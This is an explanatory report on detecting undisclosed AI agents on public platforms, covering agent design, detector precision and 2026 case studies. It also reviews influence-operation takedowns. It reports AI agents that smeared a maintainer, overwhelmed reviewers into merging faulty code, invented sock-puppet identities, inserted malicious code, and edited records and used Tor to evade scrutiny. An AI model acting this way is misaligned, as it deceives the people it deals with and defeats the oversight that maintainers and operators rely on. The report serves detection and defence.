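# Identifying autonomous AI agents that pose as independent contributors on public platforms

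## What an undisclosed AI agent is and what detecting one means

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as posting messages or submitting code, with little human direction. Some agents have accounts on social networks, forums, wikis and code-hosting sites, where they take part for weeks under a name and biography. An undisclosed agent is one whose account gives people it deals with no notice that it is a machine. Its operator is the person or organisation that started it and could stop it.

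A forum reader has little evidence of who or what runs an account beyond a username, perhaps a picture, a joining date and a trail of plausible posts. The maintainer of a software project sees much the same, plus code. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, and its page holds the discussion, the history of the changes and the results of automated tests. Maintainers accept or refuse the proposal. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?* describes them as the contributors who drive a project's vision and manage its organisation. Nothing on the pull request's page records who or what wrote the changes. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent that sent a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, in February 2026 had picked an issue labelled "Good first issue", which is where human newcomers usually start.

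Who is behind an account matters even when the contribution is good. Forum readers judge an opinion partly by how many people share it, but ten people who agree are better evidence than one only if they made up their minds separately. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on this independence, and that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. One operator with fifty convincing accounts can therefore make an opinion look like the majority view. On a software project, the number of voices matters less, but a maintainer needs someone to go back to when the code breaks.

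### How an agent keeps an account going

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) counts software as an agent rather than a chatbot if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, uses a stricter definition. An agent must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, and to change things on a computer as well as chat.

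OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind the matplotlib account, is a convenient example of how such an agent is built. The operator first picks a model, and may rotate among several providers. The matplotlib operator did this so that no one company had the full picture, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Plain text files hold the agent's instructions and memory. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* lists the main ones as a description of personality and style, a set of rules of conduct, a long-term memory file, and a folder of dated daily notes. Tools let the agent run commands, drive a browser or send email, and a scheduler wakes it up. Finally, the agent needs accounts, which it can struggle to set up alone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents for two weeks and had to give them a good deal of help to set up email.

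In outline, a cycle starts when the scheduler fires, by default every 30 minutes. The framework combines the text files and recent messages into a single prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns text that may include a command, such as one to list new mentions of the account. The framework executes the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the agent has posted its reply or the model returns a fixed code word for "nothing to do", which the framework silently discards. The agent also writes notes to its log during the cycle.

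Those notes matter because the model retains nothing between sessions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* states, "Mental notes do not survive a restart." A persona, meaning the name, biography, style and remembered history that an account presents as its own, is therefore text on a disk that the framework repeatedly feeds to the model. If an agent mentions in June an argument it had in April, it has retrieved that information from its stored text.

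An agent can lose its persona when the text that defines it is left out of a session. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent named Paul that had suddenly begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. This happened because a software fault made the framework leave out the persona text when a session resumed, although it supplied the text when the session began. In tests, the agent slipped out of the persona in 37 of 40 sessions when the text appeared only on the first turn, often falling back on the model's default identity, Claude. It slipped in none of 20 sessions when the text appeared on every turn. Even without the text on later turns, the persona could survive for a while after a rich conversation with a human, with no slips in 20 sessions.

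These results concern only one model, but they are discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect agents by waiting for them to break persona. A correctly configured agent kept its persona throughout, and OpenClaw has since fixed the fault by default. Of the 37 faulty replies, the old delivery software would have withheld 9 from the user and removed a telltale code word from 19 more. *AI YOU Town* (2026) offers similar evidence. Periodically refreshing a memory summary kept fictional characters more consistent over 100-turn dialogues than the opening description and the full transcript did.

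"Little human direction" is a matter of degree. In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, humans initiated most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone. The matplotlib agent's operator reported sending it replies of five to ten words. Both accounts date from early 2026 and probably underestimate what agents do unattended now, but they show why it is misleading to say only that "the AI did it" or "a person did it" when a person often did a small part.

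### Scripted bots, paid trolls and agents

Fake participants existed before language models. Early social bots, automated accounts on social networks, followed fixed scripts, and *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes them as often easy to spot by their thin profiles, repeated messages and obvious activity patterns. Paid trolls were harder to spot because a person wrote the posts, but people write slowly and need wages. The standard example of paid trolling is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. An LLM agent costs only what software costs to run, and it can respond to what others say almost as well as a troll can. In many current campaigns, a model drafts posts in bulk and people select, edit and publish them.

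### Four questions that get run together

When someone calls an account "AI", they may be answering any of these:

- Did a machine write this text?
- Does a machine run this account?
- Do several accounts have one operator?
- Is there an answerable person behind it, someone whom others can reach and who accepts responsibility?

The answers come apart in perfectly ordinary cases.

| Case | Machine-written text? | Machine-run account? | Several accounts, one operator? | Answerable person? |
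|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who translates their own posts with AI | Yes, in part | No | No | Yes |
| A bot with an honest label and a named operator | Often | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| A paid troll with twenty profiles | No | No | Yes | No |
| A developer who reviews and signs AI-written code | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An undisclosed agent with a single account | Yes | Yes | No | None that others can find |

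An account's text is the easiest evidence to test, but probably the least informative about whether the account belongs to an AI agent. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Most of those pages presumably belong to people and businesses who aren't posing as anyone. The same goes for forum posts. A Hacker News moderator, dang, traced a number of suspected users and found that most had used a tool, such as a grammar checker, that they did not think of as AI editing. A ban on text that shows signs of AI use would catch these users, and whether it should is a separate question from whether a program runs the account.

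Behaviour is a better guide than prose to whether a machine runs an account. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, is an unusual test case because people there had reason to pose as machines. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how evenly each account spaced its posts. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% kept the regular rhythm of a scheduler and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human prompting. Regular timing is solid evidence of automation. Irregular timing is less reliable evidence and does not show that a human is typing, because, as *Autoreflection* (2026) explains, an agent also posts off schedule when somebody mentions it, when a rate limit delays it or when its owner's laptop shuts down.

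Moltbook also shows why it helps to count operators separately from accounts. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind them, or about 88 agents per human account. Extra accounts that make one party look like several are called sock puppets, and platforms call their organised, deceptive use coordinated inauthentic behaviour. This behaviour doesn't require a language model, and a lone agent with one account doesn't engage in it.

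Some communities care most about whether a person is answerable for a contribution. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows AI help with code but forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, by which a contributor certifies the right to submit the work. A human must review the code, sign, and take full responsibility. A contribution written entirely by AI can meet this rule.

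An operator who keeps a product's default settings may well end up with an undisclosed agent without planning to deceive anyone. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 products at the end of 2025 and, for 21 of them, found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Six of the 30 identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

### How often a detector is right

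A detector is a statistical model that scores an account, a text or a code change for signs of automation, and flags those above some threshold. Four quantities describe how it does:

- Recall is the share of real agents that it flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of agents among all the accounts examined.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are agents.

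Developers tend to advertise recall and the false positive rate. The person looking at a flagged account wants precision, which depends on the base rate as well. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

On a site with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them agents, a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 agents and 19,800 of the 990,000 humans. Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flags would be correct, a precision of about 32%, so about two in three flagged accounts would belong to humans. The detector's overall accuracy of about 98% is misleading, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of accounts correctly.

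The table varies one number at a time from that starting point.

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 5,000 | 19,800 | 20% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 2% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

If agents learn to evade detection and recall drops to 50%, precision falls to about 20%. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 34%, so a substantial improvement requires fewer false positives. The same problem arises in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that a system for detecting network intruders must have a low false alarm rate to be useful, however many intruders it catches.

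The last row of the table shows why benchmark precision can be misleading. Researchers often test on sets with equal numbers of bots and humans, where this detector would have 98% precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes the general point that precision changes with the base rate, while the usual curve of recall against false positive rate does not.

Nobody knows the base rate of undisclosed agents on an open platform, and running a detector on the platform is not enough to find out. Gallwitz (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, made this objection to a decade of work with Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts. One of its scores assumed that about half of all accounts were bots and another assumed 15%, so estimates of how common bots were based on these scores partly reflected those assumptions.

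The true share of agents can still be estimated if somebody has measured the detector's errors independently. In the example, the detector flags 2.93% of accounts. Subtracting the 2% false positive rate and dividing by recall minus that rate (0.93) gives the true share, 1%. Visokay and colleagues use a much more elaborate version of this correction for web pages, and estimate false positives partly from pages that crawlers saved before 2022, when almost no AI text existed. But when agents are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. Assuming a rate of 2.5% instead of 2% cuts it by more than half. Even a perfect estimate of how many agents a site has doesn't show which of the 29,300 flagged accounts are agents.

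Whether missing an agent is worse than flagging a person depends on what happens after the flag. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* that missed bots let harm grow, while false accusations reduce users' trust. At 32% precision, a maintainer who responds to a flag by asking the contributor a question loses a few minutes when the flag is wrong, but a platform that closes every flagged account removes about two people for every agent.

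## Reported cases of agents that passed as contributors

Four cases from 2026 have enough of a public record to reconstruct in some detail. All four happened on software projects, probably because a maintainer has to look at a pull request before accepting it and the discussion stays public afterwards, whereas a forum post can go by without anyone reading it closely. The agents varied widely in how much they hid that they were AI, and the one in the best-known case disclosed it on its own website.

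### MJ Rathbun, February

The GitHub profile of crabby-rathbun described "MJ Rathbun" as a scientific coder who searched public repositories for small bugs to fix. It included ratings of Rathbun's skills in five programming languages and a crustacean fact of the day, but did not mention AI. People who knew the field could find hints, since OpenClaw's branding features lobsters and crabs and the account had a public copy of OpenClaw's code. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* dates the account to 31 January and traces the name to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who studied crustaceans.

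On 10 February the account sent matplotlib a pull request that replaced one function call with another in three files, with benchmarks showing a 36% speed-up. According to *WTF*, an early news report by Mossdorf, the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it the next day. His explanation began, "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent". He could identify the agent just by looking at a website that it maintained itself.

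On his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib's maintainers want any new code to involve a human who understands the change, and they had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself, and he spent longer writing it up than he would have spent making the change because he wanted a newcomer to get some practice, which an agent doesn't need. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

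About 30 to 40 minutes after the refusal, according to Longterm Wiki's timeline, the agent published a post on its own blog titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had found performance fixes among Shambaugh's past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. It attributed the refusal to insecurity and a wish to "protect his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post on the pull request and apologised there later the same day. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link directly to its post.

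The account disclosed that it was an AI in some places but not others. It did so on its website, and when someone on GitHub asked whether it was human, it replied that it was an AI assistant, "not a human, though I participate in GitHub like one". There was no disclosure in its pull request or profile, so a maintainer who read only those could have taken it for a human scientific coder who liked crabs.

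The operator was much harder to find than the agent. Longterm Wiki lists the leads as two email addresses, a domain name that someone had presumably paid for, and the times of the account's earliest changes, which a person probably made. None of them revealed the operator's name. The operator eventually came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's own blog, which showed at least that the poster controlled the blog. The statement, reproduced on The Shamblog, calls the project a "social experiment" and denies that the operator ordered the attack or read it before it was published. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account went quiet when it was about two and a half weeks old.

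The operator also released the persona file, which is fairly mild and contains no instruction to harass anyone. It includes the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't be an asshole", along with instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when right. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added, because OpenClaw allows an agent to rewrite its own file.

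Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked without instruction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an AI was responsible. His best evidence is the activity log. In the reconstruction on The Shamblog, the account worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He also noticed that the agent's posts used straight apostrophes and tidy prose, while the operator's statement had curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes, which suggests two different writers.

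Those 59 hours are good evidence that a program ran the account, but they help very little in working out whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point. An anonymous author could also have made up the statement and the persona file. Willison noted at the time that an operator can trivially prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control. The log can also be misread. Shambaugh plotted the account's activity by time of day and concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake, since the agent was so often replying to them.

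### Kai Gritun, February

The GitHub account "Kai Gritun" was created on 1 February, one day after Rathbun's. Nothing on GitHub identified it to maintainers as an AI agent. In two weeks it sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories. The ones that maintainers accepted added 23 commits, or recorded changes, to 22 of the projects.

The agent emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. It told him "I'm an autonomous AI agent" and offered to take on some of PouchDB's open issues, starting small "to prove quality". It also mentioned at least six changes that OpenClaw had accepted from it. A check of its background then turned up the 103 pull requests.

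The agent opened barely more than one pull request per repository, so no project received many. Each maintainer saw a newcomer proposing a small change, as most newcomers do. The total looks suspicious only to someone who checks the account's activity across projects, and a person reviewing a small fix has little reason to do that.

In the email, the agent was already citing its accepted changes as a track record to get work on another project. The record was real, in that maintainers had accepted the code. But maintainers tend to read such a record as a sign of commitment, since a human with several accepted changes has usually spent many evenings on them, and an agent can produce the same record in days.

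It is hard to say whether the 22 projects lost anything. If the changes were good, the projects got free fixes, though from a contributor who might not be around to repair them. Other maintainers were more worried about the trend. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that low-quality AI submissions were mostly hitting the largest projects, which have more people to deal with them, and that maintainers of smaller projects feared they would be next. James Ranson, who maintains a project called Trickster, said, "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target".

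### The Fedora contributor, April to May

Rathbun and Gritun were new identities with no history, but the agent that worked through the bug tracker of Fedora, a Linux distribution, used a real contributor's account.

On 27 May Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, wrote to this contributor and copied two of the project's mailing lists. Williamson had concluded that the man was using "some kind of agentic AI system" to resolve bugs, with erratic results. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports, although it maintained none of the affected packages and so couldn't fix them in Fedora. It had closed reports as soon as it proposed a fix to the outside project that wrote the software, before the fix had reached Fedora's users. It had dismissed other reports as "not a bug", sometimes with a comment that largely repeated what the reporter had written. In one reply it confidently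 blamed a fault on firmware and recommended a difficult and possibly harmful driver installation.

The most serious incident involved Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The agent submitted an incorrect fix and answered each objection with more generated text until, in Williamson's words, it "overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

A careless human newcomer could make any of these mistakes once or twice, but is less likely to make dozens of them across unrelated packages. Williamson also described several of the comments as clearly written by a language model, but his case was much easier to prove from the conduct, which he could check against Fedora's rules.

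Williamson then reviewed all the account's activity on the tracker that year. The activity in January looked legitimate. He dates the first suspicious change to 7 April, but his next sentence implies 27 April, so one date is probably an error. The account first assigned itself a bug on 12 May and regularly behaved suspiciously from then on. The agent therefore operated for 30 to 50 days before anyone raised the alarm on the lists, and it was busy for about two weeks of that time. He also found that two GitHub accounts and one account on the code site of KDE, a desktop software project, had submitted related changes.

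Anaconda's developers had dealt with the pull requests on GitHub. One of them wrote that the team spent a lot of time reviewing those from "what initially looked like a new eager contributor". After a while something seemed off, but the replies stayed "a bit weird, but still *plausible*", and the contributor neither argued nor ignored questions. This account is milder than Williamson's, but both can be true, because a stream of polite, plausible answers can wear a reviewer down.

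Some of the code reached users. The Anaconda team reverted the incorrect fix, but It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that two related pull requests had already shipped in version 45.5 of the installer. The blog post *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026) says that version 45.5 came out on 26 May, the day before Williamson's email, and that version 45.6 removed the bad code on 2 June. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, from the Linux news site LWN, reports that several outside projects also received pull requests and accepted some of them. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges.

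In the first email, Williamson assumed that the contributor had set up the agent himself, and asked him to make it less autonomous. The contributor replied the same day that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. He wrote that he had regained access to his accounts that evening, and proposed a code word to mark anything he had personally verified.

The GitHub account that the man now called his official one was an hour old, and his latest emails differed from his earlier ones in style and technical headers. Williamson suspected that a language model had written or helped to write these emails too. He set out three possibilities: the man's explanation was accurate, the man had been running the agent all along, or an attacker who still controlled his address had sent the emails. Williamson wrote that he didn't know which was true, and apologised for any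 offence in raising the second. It's FOSS reports the hijacking as fact, but the mailing list thread doesn't establish it.

The motive is also unclear. Williamson found nothing that looked "outright *malicious*". The Anaconda developer pointed out that this isn't very reassuring. In the attack on the compression tool xz, discovered in 2024, a new contributor also first made harmless changes and gained trust, then used that trust to insert a backdoor.

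### The AI Security Institute's test, July

The most elaborate deception occurred unplanned during a routine evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the evaluation, in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models and gave the agents access to the open internet, mainly so that they could download tools.

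In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers. Without being asked to, it then created several fake identities, or sock puppets, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its pull request. When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

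The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code in a purpose-built isolated environment. Neither needed to prove that a machine controlled the accounts. Supporters who vouch for a change can make it look popular without making the code safe, and a reviewer who reads the code can ignore them.

AISI found out separately. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the pull request, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. A well-resourced operator therefore went up to three days without knowing that its agent was posing as other people. This makes it easier to believe the matplotlib operator's claim of not having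 known about the attack in advance, though it doesn't confirm it.

One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. An investigator who assumes that one account means one continuous agent could therefore be wrong. This reuse also means the runs weren't independent, so the figure of 9 in 43 is a poor guide to how often a fresh agent would behave this way.

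AISI gives other caveats. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and says the models are not commercially available in that configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise, and calls the evidence mixed. It found no resulting real-world harm, and doesn't know how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

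These substantial reservations matter less to whether this can happen than to how often it would. An agent built on a 2026 model made up several people and had them argue for its code on a live platform, and AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

### What exposed each account

| Case | Account age at discovery | Claimed identity | Time to discovery | Giveaway | Discoverer |
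|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | 11 days | A "scientific coder" on GitHub, an OpenClaw agent on its website | About a day after the matplotlib pull request | Its own website | Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer |
| Kai Gritun | About two weeks | An ordinary contributor on GitHub | About two weeks after the account opened | Its own email | Nolan Lawson, who received the email |
| Fedora | Established account, legitimate activity in January | An existing human contributor | 30 or 50 days after the first suspicious change | Misuse of the bug tracker, and comments that read as machine-written | Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team |
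| AISI test | Three days at most | Several invented people | Three days at most | Malicious code; traffic through Tor | The project's maintainer; AISI's security team |

In the published accounts, nobody used a detector to identify any of these four agents. Two disclosed what they were, and people exposed them by reading what they had written about themselves. Machine-sounding prose contributed to one discovery, at Fedora, where there had also been weeks of visible misconduct. The AISI agent's code was dangerous enough to justify rejecting it no matter who submitted it.

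The agent that lasted longest was the only one with an established account. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but a genuine history would plausibly make people less suspicious. A rule against brand-new accounts would have temporarily stopped the other three agents, but it would not have kept this one off the bug tracker.

### Agents that nobody noticed

The table includes only agents that somebody noticed and wrote about. Four reported cases are compatible with a few dozen such agents in 2026 or with many thousands. Nobody can calculate recall from these cases either, because the table omits the agents that went undetected.

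Reported cases overrepresent agents that are candid, clumsy or aggressive. Shambaugh closed Rathbun's pull request as a matter of routine, and the incident would have ended there if the agent had moved on to another project. Gritun's code had gone into 22 projects before the agent emailed Lawson, and without that email there might have been no case to report. An agent that stays polite, follows a project's conventions and never discloses that it is an agent is the most likely to be missed, so the giveaways in the table probably make detection look easier than it is.

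Human steering is just as hard to determine from the outside. For Rathbun, the only evidence is an anonymous statement and one well-informed person's estimate of the odds. Gritun called itself autonomous in an email, but a person could have written the email or told the agent what to put in it. In the Fedora case, it is unclear who was operating the agent. Only AISI had full transcripts of what its agents did, and it still couldn't establish what they took to be real.

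News coverage of these cases isn't always reliable. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article on the matplotlib case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh, then admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them and withdrew the article. Much of the other information about the case comes from Shambaugh's own posts. They are careful and include downloadable data, but he was the target of the attack and could see only what the agent did in public. Private records, such as sign-up details, network addresses and logs of model use, might settle questions about such cases, but platforms and AI companies hold most of those records.

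## Investigations by platforms and AI companies

A takedown report is a company's published description of the deceptive accounts it removed and how it found them. It is usually the closest outsiders get to the company's private records. Most of the reports relevant to undisclosed agents cover influence operations, in which an organised group tries to sway opinion while hiding its identity.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes groups of accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) defines this as networks of accounts, Pages and other assets "working together to mislead people using false identities". Meta judges accounts by how they behave, regardless of what they post, and the definition doesn't mention AI. A takedown is therefore good evidence that several accounts had one operator, but it may not show whether a machine ran them.

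### From a lead to a takedown

Investigations often start with a lead from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, includes a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic found after a tip from OpenAI. It also includes a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that came to light through All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group. Other leads come from a company's own detection systems or from staff who are already investigating a region.

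Investigators then look for other accounts with the same operator. Anthropic's best-documented example is a network of about 70 fake local news sites, which it traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalism, with a slant to suit each audience. Every site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments and spread the links. Several things tied the network together:

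- On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.
- Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025.
- Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photos.
- All the sites ran from a single deployment, which belonged to one hosting account.

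Timing alone would be weak evidence, because real newspapers often publish the same agency story at the same moment and many unrelated accounts open in any June. A shared deployment is much stronger evidence, because whoever controls it controls what all 70 sites publish.

Payment records can help too. One Russian network that Meta removed claimed to be a research institute in Israel, but the people behind it had paid for about $6,400 of advertising mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, an odd mix of currencies for an Israeli institute.

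Finally, the company bans the accounts and usually shares "indicators", such as domain names and account handles, so that other companies can look for the rest of the network. A network can run for weeks before the company bans it. Anthropic dates the signs of coordination between the news sites to September 2025, but its report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network probably ran for at least another eleven weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

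Banned campaigns often return. Meta first reported on Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, in 2022. Its activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026, then resumed in March with a new target, the Hungarian election.

### How companies rate reach

OpenAI and Anthropic rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution and more public exposure. Anthropic put the news sites in Category Two because the network used several platforms but hardly anyone outside it seems to have paid attention. The Central African operation was rated Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day.

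Ratings from different companies aren't quite comparable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Category Three as activity on multiple platforms with some signs of breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the same rating to a Bangladeshi fake-news operation but reported no evidence that its videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. The scale also measures only how far content spread, so a Category One network may have been highly automated or very hard to find.

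In late August, X reported that it had taken down a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Only 200 of the accounts, or 0.1%, had posted about AI data centres, claiming that the centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* notes that X didn't say what the rest were posting.

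X named none of the accounts, but Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, was able to check part of the claim, as *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports. Linvill noticed an obscure hashtag in the screenshots X had published and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, but Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

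### What an AI company can see

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had included the same hashtag and at least two of X's example images. The two companies were therefore probably describing some of the same accounts, so counting their reports as separate discoveries would be a mistake.

On X, the accounts appeared to belong to Americans complaining about electricity prices, but OpenAI could see that their operators wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of Americans. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and avoid detection by platforms. OpenAI concluded from this material that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

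OpenAI's report also covers a second group of ChatGPT users, who produced posts against US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked this group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. Its evidence was that the accounts spreading this claim repeatedly promoted the accounts that carried the group's posts, and that accounts from both sets once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts were also all new, with few or no followers. This is reasonable evidence of a connection, but OpenAI has an interest in the finding, because it was one of the network's targets and data centres are essential to its business.

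Anthropic describes its position as "upstream" of social media, because it may find an operation while people are still setting it up. It can also learn things that operators hide from everyone else. For example, three groups of Iranian propagandists accessed Claude using foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. But they then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and job roles in their conversations with it.

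An AI company can sometimes read the software that fake accounts use to evade detection. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and linked the account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. It "warmed up" each one by making it look like an ordinary user before putting it to work, and regularly renewed its cookies and network address, which X might otherwise use to connect the accounts. Customers could set how many artificial views a target should get, and Anthropic saw one request for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account.

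AI companies' investigations also have gaps. The companies don't see how accounts sign up and log in to a social network, and they often can't tell where somebody has posted a model's output. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify these figures because they came from the operator's own tools. A single company may not see all of an operation's AI use either, because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

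Banning someone from an AI service also doesn't remove their social media accounts. In the case described in OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users behind a Chinese network, but part of the network kept posting on X until Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found it. Much of the Malaysian software could presumably also keep running without Claude.

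Companies find more when they combine their records. OpenAI investigated AI-written social media posts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly an expert community in Israel. It traced the ChatGPT users to Russia and shared what it knew with Meta, which found and removed accounts and Pages on Facebook and Instagram. A detector for AI-written text would have been little help with the institute's website, because most of the content was plagiarized. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people.

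These investigations depend on operators sending their prompts to a company that monitors them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are freely available, can run it on their own computers. The model's developer then has no prompts to investigate and no account to ban. OpenAI observes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally, and doesn't know why the operators in its June report chose ChatGPT instead. Its reports, like Anthropic's, cover only people who used a monitored service, so they probably underrepresent the most careful operators.

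### Six networks from the 2026 reports

| Network | Reported by | Size | Main evidence published | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | Meta | 35 accounts | Unspecified links to Iran; exclusive use of US and Canadian proxy or hosting addresses | About 79,400 Instagram followers |
| Israeli influence-for-hire network | Meta | 1,259 accounts and 4 Pages | Unspecified links to people in Israel; clusters of automated commenters | About 248,000 Instagram followers |
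| International Burke Institute | OpenAI and Meta | 15 accounts and 9 Pages on Meta's platforms | Russian-language prompts; AI-written promotional posts | About 200 Instagram followers; 10,000 to 20,000 for typical Telegram channels |
| Data-centre posts | OpenAI and X | 200 accounts, by X's count | Chinese-language prompts; uploaded work reports | Little or none |
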